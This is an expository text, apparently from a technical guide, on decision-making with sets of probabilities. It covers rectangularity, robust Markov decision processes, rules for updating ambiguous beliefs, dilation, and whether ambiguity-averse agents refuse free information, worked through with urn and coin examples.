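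Now suppose she learns whether the ball is yellow. The chance of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and if the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black ranges from 1/3 to 1. These chances are linked because more yellow balls mean fewer red ones. If we combine a zero chance of yellow with a conditional chance of 1 for black, we get an urn with 90 black balls, which isn't in the set, so the set isn't rectangular.

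Epstein and Schneider consider someone who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time and considers only what can still happen. They prove that she is dynamically consistent exactly when she applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in her set and the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one distribution's probabilities for the next step with other distributions' conditional probabilities for what follows. She could therefore make herself consistent by adding the missing combinations to her set.

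| Set, if she will learn whether the ball is yellow | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red between 0 and 2/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| The same, with all combinations added | 3.33 | 0 |
| Red between 1/4 and 5/12 | 5.83 | 6.67 |
| The same, with all combinations added | 5.83 | 5.71 |

After the enlargement, she plans from the start to choose black and has no reason to switch later. But she no longer has Ellsberg's preference, as Epstein and Schneider acknowledge, and they conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in some settings.

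Adding combinations is also the only way to make the set rectangular without removing the ambiguity. If the chance of yellow could take two values while the conditional chance of black stayed the same, the overall chance of black would also take two values. A rectangular set that fixes the overall chance of black at one third therefore contains only one distribution.

The smooth ambiguity model has a similar restriction. It averages over distributions instead of taking the worst, but gives extra weight to the bad ones. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it needs a condition much like rectangularity to have both properties. The multiplier criterion avoids the conflict because it satisfies the sure-thing principle. Applying θ·log E[exp(L/θ)] after each possible piece of news, and then again to the results,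 gives the same value as applying it once at the start. But when no odds are given, the criterion amounts to extra risk aversion, so a designer who uses it for its consistency is no longer defending ambiguity aversion.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward.

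Let C(s, a) be the set of distributions for the next state s′ after action a in state s. Let r be the reward for that step and γ, between 0 and 1, the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over P in C(s, a) of E_P[r + γ·v(s′)].

Here v(s) is the best total reward the agent can guarantee from state s onward. A program can start from any guess for v, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as its new guess and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

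The equation takes the worst case separately for every state and action. This is correct under state-action rectangularity, the condition that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. Bäuerle and Glauner trace this condition to economics. Garud Iyengar adopted Epstein and Schneider's property as the key assumption behind the equation, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui reached similar results at about the same time, in 2005. A weaker version, state rectangularity, allows links between the worst cases for different actions in the same state, but not between states, and the agent may then have to randomize.

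*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives examples of what can go wrong without rectangularity. In a simplified version of one, an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. Both rooms share the same unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In room A the agent receives 1 with probability 1 − p. In room B it can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept and win 1 with probability p but otherwise lose 1.

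If the agent plans before it knows which room it will be in, it does best by accepting the gamble half the time. Its expected reward is then ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1) = 0.25 for every p, because the gamble offsets the risk in room A. Once the agent is in room B, however, accepting has a worst-case expected reward of −1, so an agent that recomputes its plan declines. An agent that always declines loses this hedge without anyone tricking it, and its expected reward of ½(1 − p) can be as low as 0.

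The computation also becomes much harder. Grand-Clément credits Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem with proving in 2013 that the best policy may have to depend on the entire history. Even finding the worst-case reward of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent earns a reward only in its starting state, and the set links the transition probabilities so that the worst case keeps the agent away for as long as possible. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state once before returning, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is NP-hard.

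Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman approach gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular when mixtures of its members are included. A designer with a single reward function may not need this condition, since some other sets work well for limited classes of rewards.

### What rectangularity costs

Suppose a machine succeeds with a fixed probability p each time an agent uses it, and the agent knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A ticket pays 10 if the first use succeeds and the second fails. The chance of this is p(1 − p), which is lowest at the two ends of the range, where it equals 0.24, so the ticket is worth at least 2.40.

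A rectangular set also allows the success rate to be 0.4 on the first use and 0.6 on the second. The lowest chance of a payoff then falls to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the ticket is worth 1.60. An agent that uses this set would refuse to buy the ticket for 2.00, although the expected payoff is at least 2.40 for every success rate its designer thinks possible. The relative gap widens over longer sequences. The worst-case chance that success and failure alternate for ten uses is about 0.0008 with a single rate and 0.0001 with the rectangular set.

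In return, the agent's plans become consistent. Suppose that after a success it can exchange the ticket for a certain 5.

| | Value at the start, single rate | Value at the start, rectangular set | Value after a success, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 2.40 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Exchange it for 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

With a single unknown rate, the agent plans to keep the ticket, but after a success it prefers the exchange. With the rectangular set, it plans the exchange from the start and makes it. Both agents end up exchanging, and for both the true worst case is 2.00. The rectangular set makes the plan match the later choice, but the agent still misses the guarantee of 2.40 it could have had by keeping the ticket.

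Rectangularity can also make learning useless. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, simplified here to two buttons, one button always works and the other never does. In the static formulation, the worst case is a single assignment that holds from beginning to end. The agent can therefore press one button at random, see whether it works, and then always press the one that does. Over ten presses it can expect 9.5 successes, whichever button works.

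In a nested formulation, the worst case can change at every step. Bäuerle and Glauner describe it as a game in which nature responds to each of the agent's actions. If the buttons can swap before every press, past results don't help the agent choose, and it can guarantee only 5 successes by choosing at random each time. Moving from the static to the nested formulation lets a designer solve the problem backward, one step at a time, but she may then train an agent that has no reason to learn.

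Researchers have been trying to avoid this problem. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that non-rectangular sets arise naturally when transition probabilities share parameters, and that Bellman-type equations typically fail for them. Such sets are usually hard to compute with, but Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They study sets that limit how far the probabilities can be from their estimates, measured by a type of distance called an Lp norm. Each such set is a union of infinitely many rectangular ones, which lets them compute a policy's worst-case reward much faster than by brute force. This helps a designer who can describe her uncertainty as a limit on total error, but a single unknown success rate links the steps in a different way.

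### Belief or convenience

In some problems, rectangularity matches what a designer believes. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance of going up can be anywhere in an interval, regardless of earlier steps. Similarly, if an agent buys each part from a different supplier, and one supplier's quality reveals nothing about another's, a rectangular set naturally describes the agent's uncertainty.

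If one machine makes every part, the set includes possibilities that the designer doesn't believe in. Epstein and Schneider accept this, and they distinguish the probability laws that a person considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which also reflects how she reasons backward from the end of the problem. On this view, the urn with 90 black balls belongs in her set even though she knows there is no such urn.

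This makes the theory coherent, but it weakens the usual case for a worst-case objective. A designer who says she is protecting the agent against everything that could happen can't defend refusing to pay 2.00 for the ticket, because the ticket is worth at least 2.40 in every case she thinks possible. Her reason for the refusal is to keep the agent's choices consistent over time. She could also do that by having the agent follow its original plan, which would give it the better guarantee.

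She can still use a rectangular set as a computational shortcut. It contains every distribution in the original set, so its worst case is a valid lower bound on performance, though the bound may be loose. Suppose a supplier has to certify the expected payoff of an agent that can keep or exchange the ticket. He could train the agent with the rectangular set, which yields the policy of exchanging, and then compute that policy's expected payoff for many values of p between 0.4 and 0.6. The same test on the policy of keeping the ticket would show that its lowest expected payoff is 2.40, not the 2.00 calculated with the rectangular set. With one unknown rate, this test takes a few lines of code, so he doesn't need to assume that the machine changes between uses.

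## Choose how to update a set of distributions

The buyer of the flexible ticket abandoned her plan because she applied Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in her set. There are other ways to update a set. Unlike someone with a single distribution, a person with a set also has to decide whether to keep the distributions that gave the news a low probability, and her decision can change which bet she prefers.

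### Keeping or discarding distributions

Let C be the set and N the news. Prior-by-prior updating replaces C with

{P(· | N) : P in C}.

In the urn with 30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones, N is the event that the ball drawn is not yellow. After learning N, a bet that pays 10 on black is still worth 3.33, and the same bet on red is still worth 0.

This rule drops a distribution only if it gave the observed data zero probability. Suppose a designer's set contains every possible fixed chance of heads for a coin. A distribution that puts the chance at 0.1 still puts it at 0.1 after 100 heads in a row, so her interval for the next toss is as wide as before. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025), which compares updating rules, calls this problem inertia.

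Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability:

{P(· | N) : P in C and P(N) = max over Q in C of Q(N)}.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1993, for sets with a particular mathematical structure. In the urn, "not yellow" is most probable if all sixty of the other balls are red. The buyer keeps only that distribution, so red is worth 6.67 and black 3.33, and she chooses red as she planned. But she planned to choose black if yellow would have paid nothing, and the rule makes her choose red in that case too.

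*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) gives an argument for preferring red after this news, which is that a ball that isn't yellow suggests the urn holds more red balls than yellow ones. It does suggest that, but this is a poor reason to bet on red for this draw. Someone who thinks every division of the sixty balls is equally likely will raise her estimate of the number of red balls from 30 to about 35. She will still think this ball is as likely to be black as red, because the two colors were equally likely before and the news rules out neither. Her higher estimate would only matter for a bet on another draw.

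A threshold rule is a compromise. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, analyzes the version

{P(· | N) : P in C and P(N) ≥ ρ · max over Q in C of Q(N)},

where the threshold ρ is between 0 and 1 and can depend on the news. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. Epstein and Schneider used a constant threshold in 2007 to study long-run learning, and philosophers have proposed a similar rule called Alpha Cut. With ρ = 0.75, the buyer keeps the distributions in which the chance of red was at least 5/12. The chance of black is then between 1/3 and 4/9, so black is worth 3.33 and red 5.56. She chooses black if ρ is below one half and red if it is above.

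The order of the news can also matter. Kovach shows that early news can have too much influence, because it may eliminate distributions that later news would have supported. Only a threshold of 0 is sure to prevent this.

### Counting what yellow would have paid

The infra-Bayesian rule carries forward the value of outcomes that the news has ruled out. For each distribution, the agent keeps the original chances of black and red without scaling them up to total 1. It also records what it would have earned on yellow. If λ is the chance of red and yellow would have paid 10, that amount is 10(2/3 − λ). Choosing black is then worth

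10/3 + 10(2/3 − λ),

which is lowest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 3.33. Choosing red is worth 10λ + 10(2/3 − λ), or 6.67 for every λ. These are the values the agent started with, so it still prefers red.

The rule then rescales the values. Measure payoffs from 0 to 1, and let V(f, g) be the lowest expected payoff of an act that pays f if the news is true and g if it isn't. After the news, the value of f is

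[V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

The agent subtracts one number from every option's value and divides the results by a second number, so its ranking never changes and it always carries out its plan. In the flexible-ticket example, rescaling has no effect. If yellow would have paid nothing, black goes from 3.33 to 10, red stays at 0, and the agent chooses black, again as planned.

The rule violates consequentialism, because an agent with the same news and the same two options chooses red in one case and black in the other. The agent therefore has to remember what its policy would have earned if the news had been different. When the agent assigns prior weights to several sets, the rule also multiplies each set's weight by its divisor, so a set loses all its weight if, under that set, nothing that can still happen affects the agent's worst case.

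Two older rules are special cases of this formula, Dempster's rule when the ruled-out outcomes would have paid the maximum and the Geometric rule when they would have paid the minimum. For an event A, Dempster's rule sets the new upper probability to the highest probability of "A and N" divided by the highest probability of N. The Geometric rule sets the new lower probability to the same ratio of lowest probabilities. Both rules ignore what the ruled-out outcomes would actually have paid, so each satisfies consequentialism but breaks one of the buyer's two plans.

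Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose another rule in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*. When the description leaves some probability open between several states, the decision maker first divides it among the possible pieces of news, in proportion to how many of those states fit each one. The odds between states that fit the same news can remain unknown. In the urn, the description leaves 2/3 open between red and yellow. Red fits "not yellow" and yellow fits "yellow", so each gets 1/3, and after "not yellow" black and red are equally likely.

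| Rule | Chance of black after "not yellow" | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 1/3 to 4/9 | 3.33 | 5.56 |
| Maximum likelihood or Dempster's | 1/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Geometric | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 10 | depends on the plan | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow would have paid 0 | depends on the plan | 10 | 0 |

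Gul and Pesendorfer's decision maker values bets by working backward from what they will be worth to her after the news. If she expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, she values the bets on black or yellow and on red or yellow at 5 each from the start. She never makes a plan that she will later break, but she no longer has Ellsberg's preference between those bets.

### Dilation

Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is a coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both out of sight and reports only whether they match. Both land heads with probability q/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2, so they match half the time. The chance that X landed heads is q if they match and 1 − q if they differ. Under prior-by-prior updating, either report therefore widens the chance of heads on X from exactly one half to anything between 0 and 1, an effect called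 dilation.

A ticket that pays 10 if X landed heads is worth 5 before the report and 0 after it. If the owner can exchange the ticket for 1 after hearing the report, she plans beforehand to keep it, but then exchanges it whatever she hears. Maximum-likelihood and threshold rules don't prevent this, because every value of q gave both reports a probability of one half, so the rules discard no distributions.

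Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision. They had published conditions for it in 1993. Suppose we learn whether an event N happened. If the lowest probability of an event A falls when we learn that N happened, some distribution in the set must make A less likely given N. If it also falls when we learn that N didn't happen, another distribution must make A less likely given not-N, and therefore more likely given N. So a set that dilates A contains distributions with positive and negative association between A and N. If the set is convex, it also contains one in which A and N are independent.

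Dilation is certain if both kinds of association occur among the distributions that give A its lowest probability and among those that give A its highest. The coins meet this condition because every distribution gives heads on X a probability of one half, and a match makes heads more likely if q is above one half and less likely if q is below it. In the urn, "not yellow" never makes black less likely, so the buyer's change of plan isn't a case of dilation.

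More data may not cure the problem. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation also appears asymptotically in certain models that use sets of priors.

Dilation is easier to accept once we notice that after a report of a match, "X landed heads" and "Y landed heads" are the same event, so they must have the same probability. The owner was confident about X and ignorant about Y, so she has to become less certain about X or more certain about Y, and the report gives her no obvious reason to become more certain about Y.

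### The price of avoiding dilation

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider avoiding or reducing dilation by restricting the sets of distributions a person may have or by changing the updating rule.

Rectangular sets don't dilate, because A's lowest probability at the start is an average of its lowest probabilities after the possible reports, so it can't be higher than all of them. But if we make the coins' set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, the chance of heads on the fair coin X can be anything from 0 to 1 before anyone reports, so the report can't make her less certain about it.

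Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare updating rules. In their version of the coin example, Y is the winner of a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, and nothing is known about how X and Y are related. Dempster's rule keeps the probability for X at one half after either report. But it also narrows the boxer's chance of winning from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly one half, even though the coin toss is no evidence about the fight. Gong and Meng call this narrowing "contraction" and find it as troubling as dilation. They ask why values that every possible report would rule out should not be ruled out beforehand.

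Their example of three prisoners shows a worse problem. One of A, B and C will get parole, each with probability 1/3, and the other two will be executed. A guard who knows the result tells A the name of another prisoner who will be executed. If A is getting parole, the guard can name either B or C, and he names B with an unknown probability δ. If the guard names B, A's chance of parole is δ/(1 + δ).

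| Rule | A's chance of parole, whichever name he hears |
|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 0 |

Dempster's rule in effect assumes that the guard was certain to give the name he gave whenever he could. This can't be true of both B and C. If A follows the rule and trades tickets that pay 1 if he receives parole, he will sell a ticket for 0.34 before the guard speaks and buy it back for 0.49 afterward, losing 0.15 whichever name the guard gives. A threshold rule also guarantees a loss here if ρ is above 0.75, because A's chance of parole is then above 1/3 after either name.

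Prior-by-prior updating can't fail in this way. For any one distribution, A's initial chance is an average of its chances after the two names, so the two updated intervals can't both lie above the initial one or both lie below it. For the same reason, the rule can't contract every interval. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids the loss because selling at 0.34 and then buying at 0.49 is never the best plan at the start. A designer who wants to keep consequentialism and avoid sure losses therefore has good reason to accept dilation. But Gong and Meng also show that prior-by-prior updating cannot learn if it starts from complete ignorance, however strong the data.

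### When to ignore the news

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) treats the problem as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie must pick before the report, the ticket owner's best plan is to ignore the report and keep her ticket on X, which guarantees an expected payoff of 5. If he can pick after the report, keeping the ticket guarantees nothing, and she should exchange it for 1. She changes her mind when she plans for the first game and then updates as though playing the second.

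No way of using the report can improve on the guarantee of 5. If Y is fair, the report carries no information about X, so the expected payoff is at most 5 however the report is used. The same reasoning applies whenever news dilates an event whose probability was exact. Seidenfeld and Wasserman's condition implies that a convex set then contains a distribution in which the news is irrelevant to the event. So for bets on that event alone, no plan can guarantee more than the best plan that ignores the news.

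Always ignoring news would be a mistake. If Y's chance of heads were between 0.9 and 1, she could guarantee an expected payoff of at least 9 by betting on heads for X after a match and tails after a mismatch. A program can find out whether to use the report by computing its whole plan before the report arrives.

### An experimental comparison

Peden and colleagues tested updating rules on a simulated coin whose chance of heads, unknown to the players, was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Each test lasted 1,000 games. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then buy a ticket on heads for the next toss at a random price d, buy a ticket on tails at 1 − d, or abstain. A winning ticket paid 1. Players remembered all earlier tosses.

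The benchmark was a Bayesian player with a flat prior. The prior-by-prior and Alpha Cut players both started with a set of priors that put the chance of heads anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, and the Alpha Cut player used a threshold of 0.75. The Calibration player started with the interval from 0 to 1 and computed a new confidence interval from all the tosses so far.

The prior-by-prior and Alpha Cut players did about as well as the Bayesian when the coin was not far from fair, but worse when the bias was extreme. The two players did not differ significantly from each other. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found in a test that Dempster's rule doesn't remove the disadvantage either. Only Calibration matched the Bayesian, using an interval at just 50% confidence.

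The main problem with prior-by-prior updating was slow learning. After eight heads in nine tosses, the Bayesian put the chance of heads at 0.82 and would buy a ticket on heads at 0.70. The prior-by-prior player's interval for the chance of heads still ran from 0.08 to 0.98, and it would buy a ticket on tails at 0.30, which loses 0.20 on average if the true chance of heads is 0.9.

These results provide little evidence about worst-case agents, because the players gave three quarters of the weight to their highest expected payoff and one quarter to their lowest. Peden and colleagues chose this optimistic rule because it had done best in earlier tests. If 90% of tosses landed heads, a maxmin player with the same starting set would abstain at a price of 0.70 until it had seen about 345 tosses.

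Peden and colleagues also show that Alpha Cut can cause a sure loss in a single round. After three heads and one tail, their player puts the chance of heads between 0.74 and 0.98 and the chance of tails between 0.72 and 0.96. It would buy both tickets at 0.60 each, paying 1.20 to receive 1. But this loss occurs because the player cuts its set separately for each ticket. Kovach's rule cuts the set once, according to how well each distribution predicted the tosses, so both prices would come from the same set and the player would refuse at least one ticket.

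Another of their objections depends on how they apply the threshold. If the Alpha Cut player starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for the chance of heads and sees only heads, the interval becomes 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and never narrows. Kovach's rule, applied to the whole record of 200 heads, would leave only values above 0.998. The experiment is therefore better evidence against slow prior-by-prior learning than against threshold rules in general.

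### Retraining around new data

When new examples arrive, a designer who uses DRO usually builds a new ambiguity set around the new sample and trains again, rather than following any of these updating rules.

Suppose the hospital has n = 100 scans, ten of them portable, and lets the future share of portable scans differ from the observed share by up to 1/√n. The share can be anything from 0 to 0.20. Model 1's worst expected loss is 0.18 and Model 2's is 0.22, so the hospital chooses Model 1. A year later it has 400 recent scans, half of them portable. The new set of possible shares runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Model 1's worst expected loss is now 0.32 and Model 2's is 0.255, so the hospital switches to Model 2.

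If the hospital had treated the first set as the full list of possible fixed shares, none of the updating rules that start from that set would have led to this switch, whatever the new scans showed, because Model 1 has the lower expected loss at every share up to 0.20. Redrawing the set avoids this inertia and corrects the mistake if the first set was wrong. It also doesn't require a record of what would have happened otherwise.

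New examples normally shrink the set, but dilation can return if the designer divides her data into groups. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of 900 scans, so its error rate is between 0.17 and 0.23 by the same margin. She then sorts the patients into nine groups with 100 scans each. If the model mislabels 20% of the scans in every group, each group's interval is 0.10 to 0.30. Learning a patient's group widens the interval whichever group it is. She can reduce the widening by assuming that the groups are similar and pooling their data, but she needs a reason for that assumption.

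Redrawing the set also exposes the designer to losses over time. Suppose she trades tickets that pay 1 if the first scan after the year ends is portable. Before the year begins, she agrees to sell one for 0.21, with the sale taking effect only if half of the year's scans are portable. Under her first set, the ticket is worth at most 0.20 even then. After retraining, she would pay 0.44 to buy it back. The two trades cost her 0.23 if half the scans are portable and can never make her money. Peden and colleagues acknowledge the same kind of weakness in Calibration. This weakness could affect a company that sells long-term contracts at prices from a model it regularly retrains, but not a hospital that only labels scans.

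Whether redrawing the set is reasonable depends on what the set was for. A designer who said that it contained every distribution she considered possible has to explain why she later chose a distribution outside it. If the set was only a margin for sampling error, she expected such margins to exclude the true distribution sometimes. She can then treat "redraw the set and retrain" as a procedure and compare its average loss with that of other procedures.

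Even with retraining, an agent still needs one of the updating rules or a plan computed in advance to respond to news that arrives while it is acting. This is because news such as "not yellow" is information about the current ball rather than a new training example.

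## Check whether the learner avoids useful information

The buyer of the flexible ticket switched from red to black once she heard that the ball wasn't yellow, and she would have done better not knowing. An agent that foresees such a switch has a reason to refuse the information, and may even pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at all her data should be embarrassed. They find this especially strange because people usually appeal to ambiguity when reliable information is scarce, which should make information more valuable.

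### Why a Bayesian never refuses free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone with a single probability distribution. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners of the result.

Let E₁, …, Eₘ be the possible pieces of news, and let U(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act a given Eₖ. If she chooses without looking, she gets

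max over a of Σ P(Eₖ)·U(a | Eₖ).

If she looks first and then chooses, she can expect

Σ P(Eₖ)·[max over a of U(a | Eₖ)].

Let a* be the act she would choose without looking. Whatever the news, the best act given that news is at least as good as a*. Multiplying each of these inequalities by P(Eₖ) and summing over k shows that the second expression is at least as large as the first.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the bettor doesn't know which urn the coin picked, her expected gain is 1. If she can find out first, she will bet only on X, where her expected gain is 2.2. She may be disappointed to learn that the coin picked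 Y, but looking first raises her overall expected gain from 1 to 1.1.

"Free" means that learning changes neither the available acts nor their outcomes. A reader who refuses to hear who committed the murder in her detective novel is not a counterexample to the theorem, because knowing would spoil the book for her.

### What an ambiguity-averse agent would pay for ignorance

Suppose an agent betting on Ellsberg's urn wins 10 if the ball is yellow and must also pick black or red as a second winning color. It can pick now or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it picks now, it takes red, and the bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67. If it waits and hears that the ball isn't yellow, it will pick black, so waiting amounts to a bet on black or yellow, which is worth 3.33. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow before it picks. With the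 milder set, in which the chance of red is between 1/4 and 5/12, it would still pay up to 0.83.

The same problem arises beyond this urn. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers "B if Z happens, otherwise C" to "A if Z happens, otherwise C". If it learns whether Z has happened before choosing, it will choose A when Z has happened, and so end up with the combination it likes less. It would therefore pay something to choose before finding out. Bradley and Steele take this argument from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, and it applies to any complete ranking with this kind of reversal. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that aversion to information is typical of theories that depart from expected utility. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with sets of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence. A designer who uses the multiplier criterion and trusts no odds more than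 others avoids this problem, because her ranking is the same as expected utility with more risk aversion, so Good's proof applies.

A second example from Bradley and Steele shows how the refusal comes about. Ten black and ten white marbles are now split between the two urns in an unknown way, ten to an urn. Before the agent learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet's expected gain is 1. Afterwards, the expected gain could be anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent declines the bet and gets 0.

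Bradley and Steele picture the agent as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that X holds all the black marbles, and Mr. White is sure that Y does. Each would want to look first if they alone could choose afterward, because they would then bet only on the right urn and expect 1.5. But the committee acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, so it will decline the bet whatever it sees, and both members prefer to bet before looking. A program that scores each option with several models and judges it by the lowest score could behave the same way.

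### Separating information from commitment

Siniscalchi replies that these agents don't dislike information. An agent that looks at information knows more when it chooses, but it also chooses by its updated preferences instead of its original ones. Somebody who prefers a coin toss for 10 to a certain 2 isn't necessarily fond of risk, since the toss also pays more on average. Similarly, an agent that refuses information may only be trying to keep its later self from changing the plan.

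Siniscalchi isolates the value of information by letting the agent commit to a plan. Because the agent can always commit to ignoring news, news can only add to the available plans, and its value can't be negative. In the original urn, the news adds nothing because every combination of payoffs was already available without it.

He then changes the example so that information is useful. Without news, the agent must choose between a bet on black or yellow, worth 3.33, and a bet on red alone, worth 0. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to take the red bet unless the ball is yellow. This plan wins on red or yellow and is worth 6.67. But if the ball isn't yellow, the agent will replan and bet on black, which brings the value back to 3.33.

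| Example | Choose before the news | Look and keep to the best plan | Look and replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Siniscalchi's modified urn | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Marbles split in an unknown way | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gain from the first column to the second is the value of information, and the drop from the second to the third is the loss from replanning. In the modified urn, the gain and the loss cancel. Siniscalchi also gives a richer example in which replanning removes only part of the gain.

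Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject this defense. They say a player in a game can gain by limiting her own options because an opponent will respond to that, but an urn doesn't respond to what she does.

Siniscalchi's accounting is useful to a designer whichever of them is right about people. A program that stores its plan gets the results in the second column with almost no overhead, so if her agent gives up reward to avoid information, she should change how it replans instead of removing the sensor.

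### A rule that permits looking

Bradley and Steele look for a decision rule that treats free evidence better than maxmin does. Their rule permits every act that no other act beats under all the distributions in the set, and they prove that it always permits looking at free evidence. After each possible report, the rule permits the act that is best under any given distribution in the set. By Good's theorem, looking and then choosing those acts is at least as good under that distribution as not looking, so not looking can't be better under every distribution.

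The rule also permits, but never requires, giving up a small amount to stay ignorant. In the example with the unknown split, Mrs. Black's expected gain from looking could be −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does after each report. Staying ignorant gives slightly less than 1, so neither option clearly beats the other. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

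As with Elga's two bets, a rule that merely permits the right choices doesn't ensure that a program will make them. Suppose the designer programs it to look whenever the rule allows and to settle later ties by the worst case. It will look, decline the bet and end up with 0, when it could have had 1. To prevent this, the designer would have to settle the later choices in advance too, which again means storing a plan.

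### Information that displaces other information

Hill questions whether the refused information was free. He argues that a decision maker should evaluate "look" using the beliefs she would have after agreeing to look, and "don't look" using the beliefs she would have after declining. Representing each of these beliefs as a set of distributions, he proves that information has no negative value in any decision if and only if the set for "look" is contained in the set for "don't look". He concludes that an ambiguity-averse person refuses information only if it takes the place of other information she expected to receive.

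He returns to the investor in the drug company. If she makes no further inquiry, she expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular. The probability that it is regular is one third. Someone now offers to tell her whether it is bad. She can hold an asset that pays 10 if performance is regular or one that pays 10 if it is good. If she declines the offer and decides now, the first asset guarantees her an expected payoff of 3.33.

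In one of Hill's cases, the offer adds to the information she already expected, so she will learn the exact performance before choosing. With his probabilities, her guarantee rises to 5.56. In another case, if she accepts the offer, she will hear only whether performance is bad. Her probability for regular performance, which had been exactly one third, can then be anything from 0.13 to 0.80, and her guarantee falls to 1.33. She refuses this offer because she would lose the information she was expecting.

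This warning is sensible for systems with a limited budget for sensors or labels, where one measurement often replaces another, but it is less convincing for Ellsberg's urn. Hill's consistency condition requires the agent's set to be rectangular once the agent has agreed to hear whether the ball is yellow. As we saw, a rectangular set that keeps the chance of black at one third contains only one distribution. So an agent that agreed to listen would have to lose its ambiguity about red and yellow or begin to doubt that there are thirty black balls. Hill compares this to insurance, where the choice of policy can change the probability of damage. But an insured owner may take less care of her house, while listening doesn't change what is in the urn. A program also keeps the set its designer gave it unless she tells it to use a different one.

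### When more information is reliably better

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, finds conditions under which getting information can't make even an agent that replans worse off. The states must fall into groups with known probabilities, so that only the probabilities within each group are ambiguous. In Ellsberg's urn, the groups are black, with probability 1/3, and red or yellow, with probability 2/3. The information received must also be equally likely in every state within a group, so it can't help the agent tell red from yellow.

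Suppose a machine beeps half the time when the ball is black and three quarters of the time when it is red or yellow. The machine beeps with probability 2/3 whatever the mix of red and yellow. The chance of black is 1/4 after a beep and 1/2 after silence. The agent chooses between a ticket that pays 10 on black and one that pays 6 on red or yellow. Without the machine, the agent takes the red-or-yellow ticket, which is worth 4. With the machine, it takes the red-or-yellow ticket after a beep and the black ticket after silence, and this plan is worth 4.67. The agent has no reason to change the plan later.

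For each act, Lim replaces each group with a single state whose utility is the act's lowest expected utility within that group. The agent then reasons like a Bayesian with ordinary probabilities for the groups. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as valuable as another to every Bayesian exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Lim proves the same equivalence for maxmin agents whose sets and sources meet these conditions.

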